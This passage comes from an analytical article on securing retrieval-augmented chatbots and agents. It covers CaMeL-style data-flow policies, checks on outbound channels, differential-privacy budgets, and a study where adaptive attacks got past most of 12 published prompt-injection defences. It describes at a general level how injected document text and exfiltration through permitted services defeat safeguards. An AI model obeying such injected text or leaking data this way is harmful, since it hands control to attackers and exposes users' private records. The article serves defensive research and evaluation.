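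CaMeL also completed far fewer of the users' ordinary tasks. This is the design's main drawback, and it results from how labels spread. A summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, and so is anything calculated from that summary. After a few steps, a strict policy may block most of what a user wants. The same paper reports that another system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without completing fewer tasks, so the trade-off may come from CaMeL more than from the whole approach.

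The 23.1% success rate for planted data came from CaMeL's normal mode, which follows values as they are copied or combined. A strict mode also covers implicit flows, where untrusted text affects which step the program takes. For example, a program might pay one supplier if an order is marked urgent in an email and another if it isn't. Neither supplier's details come from the email, but its sender still determines who gets paid. Strict mode reduced the success rate to zero. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* adds that writing complete policies is much harder in a real company than in a benchmark, because somebody has to specify which data may reach each tool.

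Some requests remain unsafe under any such policy because the user has asked the assistant to trust the document. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a user who asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With the policy checks off, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, which gave the file's author the control that the design was supposed to prevent. A request to pay a bill using the details in a document creates a similar problem. Four independently built systems failed on much the same few cases, which suggests a limit of the approach itself.

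CaMeL checks its policy only when the program is about to use a tool, so the program may run for an hour before reaching a forbidden step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. Their software turns the program into a map of every path it could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, the model receives a description of the problem and tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects safe programs.

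Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper by 11 researchers at universities and companies, including IBM, Google and Microsoft, which sets out several designs of this type. All the designs prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. The paper presents this loss of usefulness as worthwhile for the security gained, and it probably is for an assistant with access to a bank account.

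These designs give much less protection to a chatbot that only answers questions, because it can produce a ranking that unfairly favours Northfield without making a tool call that a policy could block. The agent data injection study extended CaMeL's policies to cover data that reaches the user's final answer. But an answer from retrieved documents must contain retrieved data, so a policy that blocked all such data would also block every legitimate answer drawn from those documents.

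### Closing the ways out

A narrower defence tries to stop private data from leaving even if hostile text controls the model. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's Safe Url check looks for web addresses that would send information from the conversation to a third party. It shows the user what would be sent and blocks the request unless the user confirms it. The check covers several products, including OpenAI's browser and deep-research agent.

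Restricting the channels through which data can leave takes little effort and lets the assistant read anything. Its guarantee depends on knowing every channel, and EchoLeak and ReLeak both got data out through a permitted Microsoft service. It also depends on which channels the operator needs to keep open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an assistant may send email, an injected prompt can put sensitive data in a plausible message. A rule about channels would allow the message, while CaMeL would also check the data in it. Asking the user for approval is a reasonable last step, but people who approve many harmless requests a day may stop reading them.

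### Differential privacy and its budget

An attacker can also collect private data through ordinary answers. Blocking channels does not help here, because the answer is the channel. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record from the answers. It adds controlled randomness, so that the chatbot behaves almost the same whether or not the record is in the store. For every possible answer,

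probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including one patient's record can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely.

If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour is a patient at the addiction clinic, one answer protected by differential privacy at ε = 0.1 can raise that estimate to at most 52.5%, whatever the question was and whatever else the attacker knows about the system. The membership tests described earlier could raise it to 80% against a chatbot without this protection.

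The difficulty is that budgets add up. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for combining them, 100 questions at 0.1 each use a total of

100 × 0.1 = 10

At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and the limit on the attacker's estimate is above 99.99%. The attacker may learn less than that, but the guarantee no longer rules out near-certainty. More careful accounting lowers the total ε to about 5.9, if the guarantee is allowed to fail with a probability of one in 100,000, but that is still too high to be reassuring. An operator can refuse further questions once the budget runs out, which is impractical for a chatbot that people use all day, or add more randomness to each answer, which makes the answers less useful.

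One way round this is to use the budget only once. DP-SynRAG, one of the systems that Xu and colleagues reviewed, uses differential privacy to generate synthetic documents from the real ones. The chatbot then answers only from the synthetic documents, so further questions use no more of the budget.

Differential privacy preserves what many records have in common and hides what is particular to one. It could work well for a chatbot that tells researchers which side effects patients often report. A doctor who asks about one patient's allergies needs the detail that the method removes, so a permission check is the right protection there. The guarantee is also weaker for a fact that appears in several records, since the usual definition covers adding or removing only one record.

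Other methods protect the store from different people. Encrypted search, which *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* covers, can keep documents secret from the company that hosts them, but an authorised user must still receive a readable answer. SEAL-Tag tracks a series of questions and tries to limit what somebody can piece together from the answers, which is how extraction attacks that use only ordinary questions work. AURA assumes that a company's data will be stolen and alters it so that the stolen copy is less useful. This may help the company, but it doesn't help a patient whose record has leaked. Bodea and colleagues found a gap between the privacy protections researchers have proposed and those they consider mature.

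### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a defence on attacks written before it existed, but a real attacker can study the defence and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

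The attacks on the 12 defences were adaptive, meaning that each attempt took account of how the defence had handled earlier ones. Some used programs that proposed a text, tried it, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. In another test, more than 500 people competed to break the defences by hand. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported attack success rates near zero.

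One of the defences was spotlighting, which uses markers to help the model distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against it, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A second defence, which repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, did equally badly. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses spotlighting as one of several layers, including FIDES, which controls the flow of information.

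Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some settings, full access to the model, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their attack success rates therefore overstate the danger from somebody who sends one email to a chatbot they have never used. The attacks are still a fair test of claims that a defence is robust, and none of the 12 defences passed.

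This affects how far readers can rely on the system cards. The Gray Swan benchmark that OpenAI used is a fixed collection of attacks, so it does not measure what an attacker could do after studying GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own automated tests come from GPT-Red, which it also used in training. The improvement is real, but the 99.79% figure may be too optimistic against an attacker with a new method. PYMNTS reports that an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques succeeded 1% of the time against Anthropic's browser agent. That is far better than the results for the 12 defences, though the tests differ, and the article still describes it as a meaningful risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

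A guarantee like RobustRAG's does not have this weakness, because the calculation assumes that the attacker knows the whole system. The attacker's best option is to break the condition the guarantee depends on, by planting more passages or choosing a question that few honest documents answer. Xu and colleagues found that researchers have tested few retrieval defences against attackers who know them. They single out two, RobustRAG and RAGShield, the latter of which checks numerical claims against other sources and earlier dates.

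### Where researchers have concentrated their defences

Xu and colleagues sorted 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences, published up to April 2026, by the stage at which each one first acts:

| Stage | Attacks that begin there | Defences that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Stored content | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved context | 1 | 21 |
| Access to private information | 16 | 19 |

Two thirds of the attacks begin with planted or altered content, but only four of the 56 defences work at that stage. The others act after the malicious text is in the store. Many assume that this text looks unusual or that legitimate passages outnumber it, but recent attacks increasingly use fluent text that fits in with the surrounding documents.

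The table probably makes the neglect look worse than it is. Requiring two people to approve each new policy is an admission check, but nobody would publish a paper about it. A defence at a later stage can also stop an attack that began earlier, as RobustRAG does. Still, operators will find very little research that tests ways to screen incoming documents.

Nearly half of the attacks (31 of 64), including *Phantom*, aim at unknown future questions or undiscovered documents, but only two of the 56 defences cover this case. Those two, DP-SynRAG and SEAL-Tag, mainly protect private information. By this count, researchers have not yet shown that any defence against planted text protects answers across a range of future questions. Many of these defences could run on every question a chatbot receives, but their developers tested them on fixed lists of questions.
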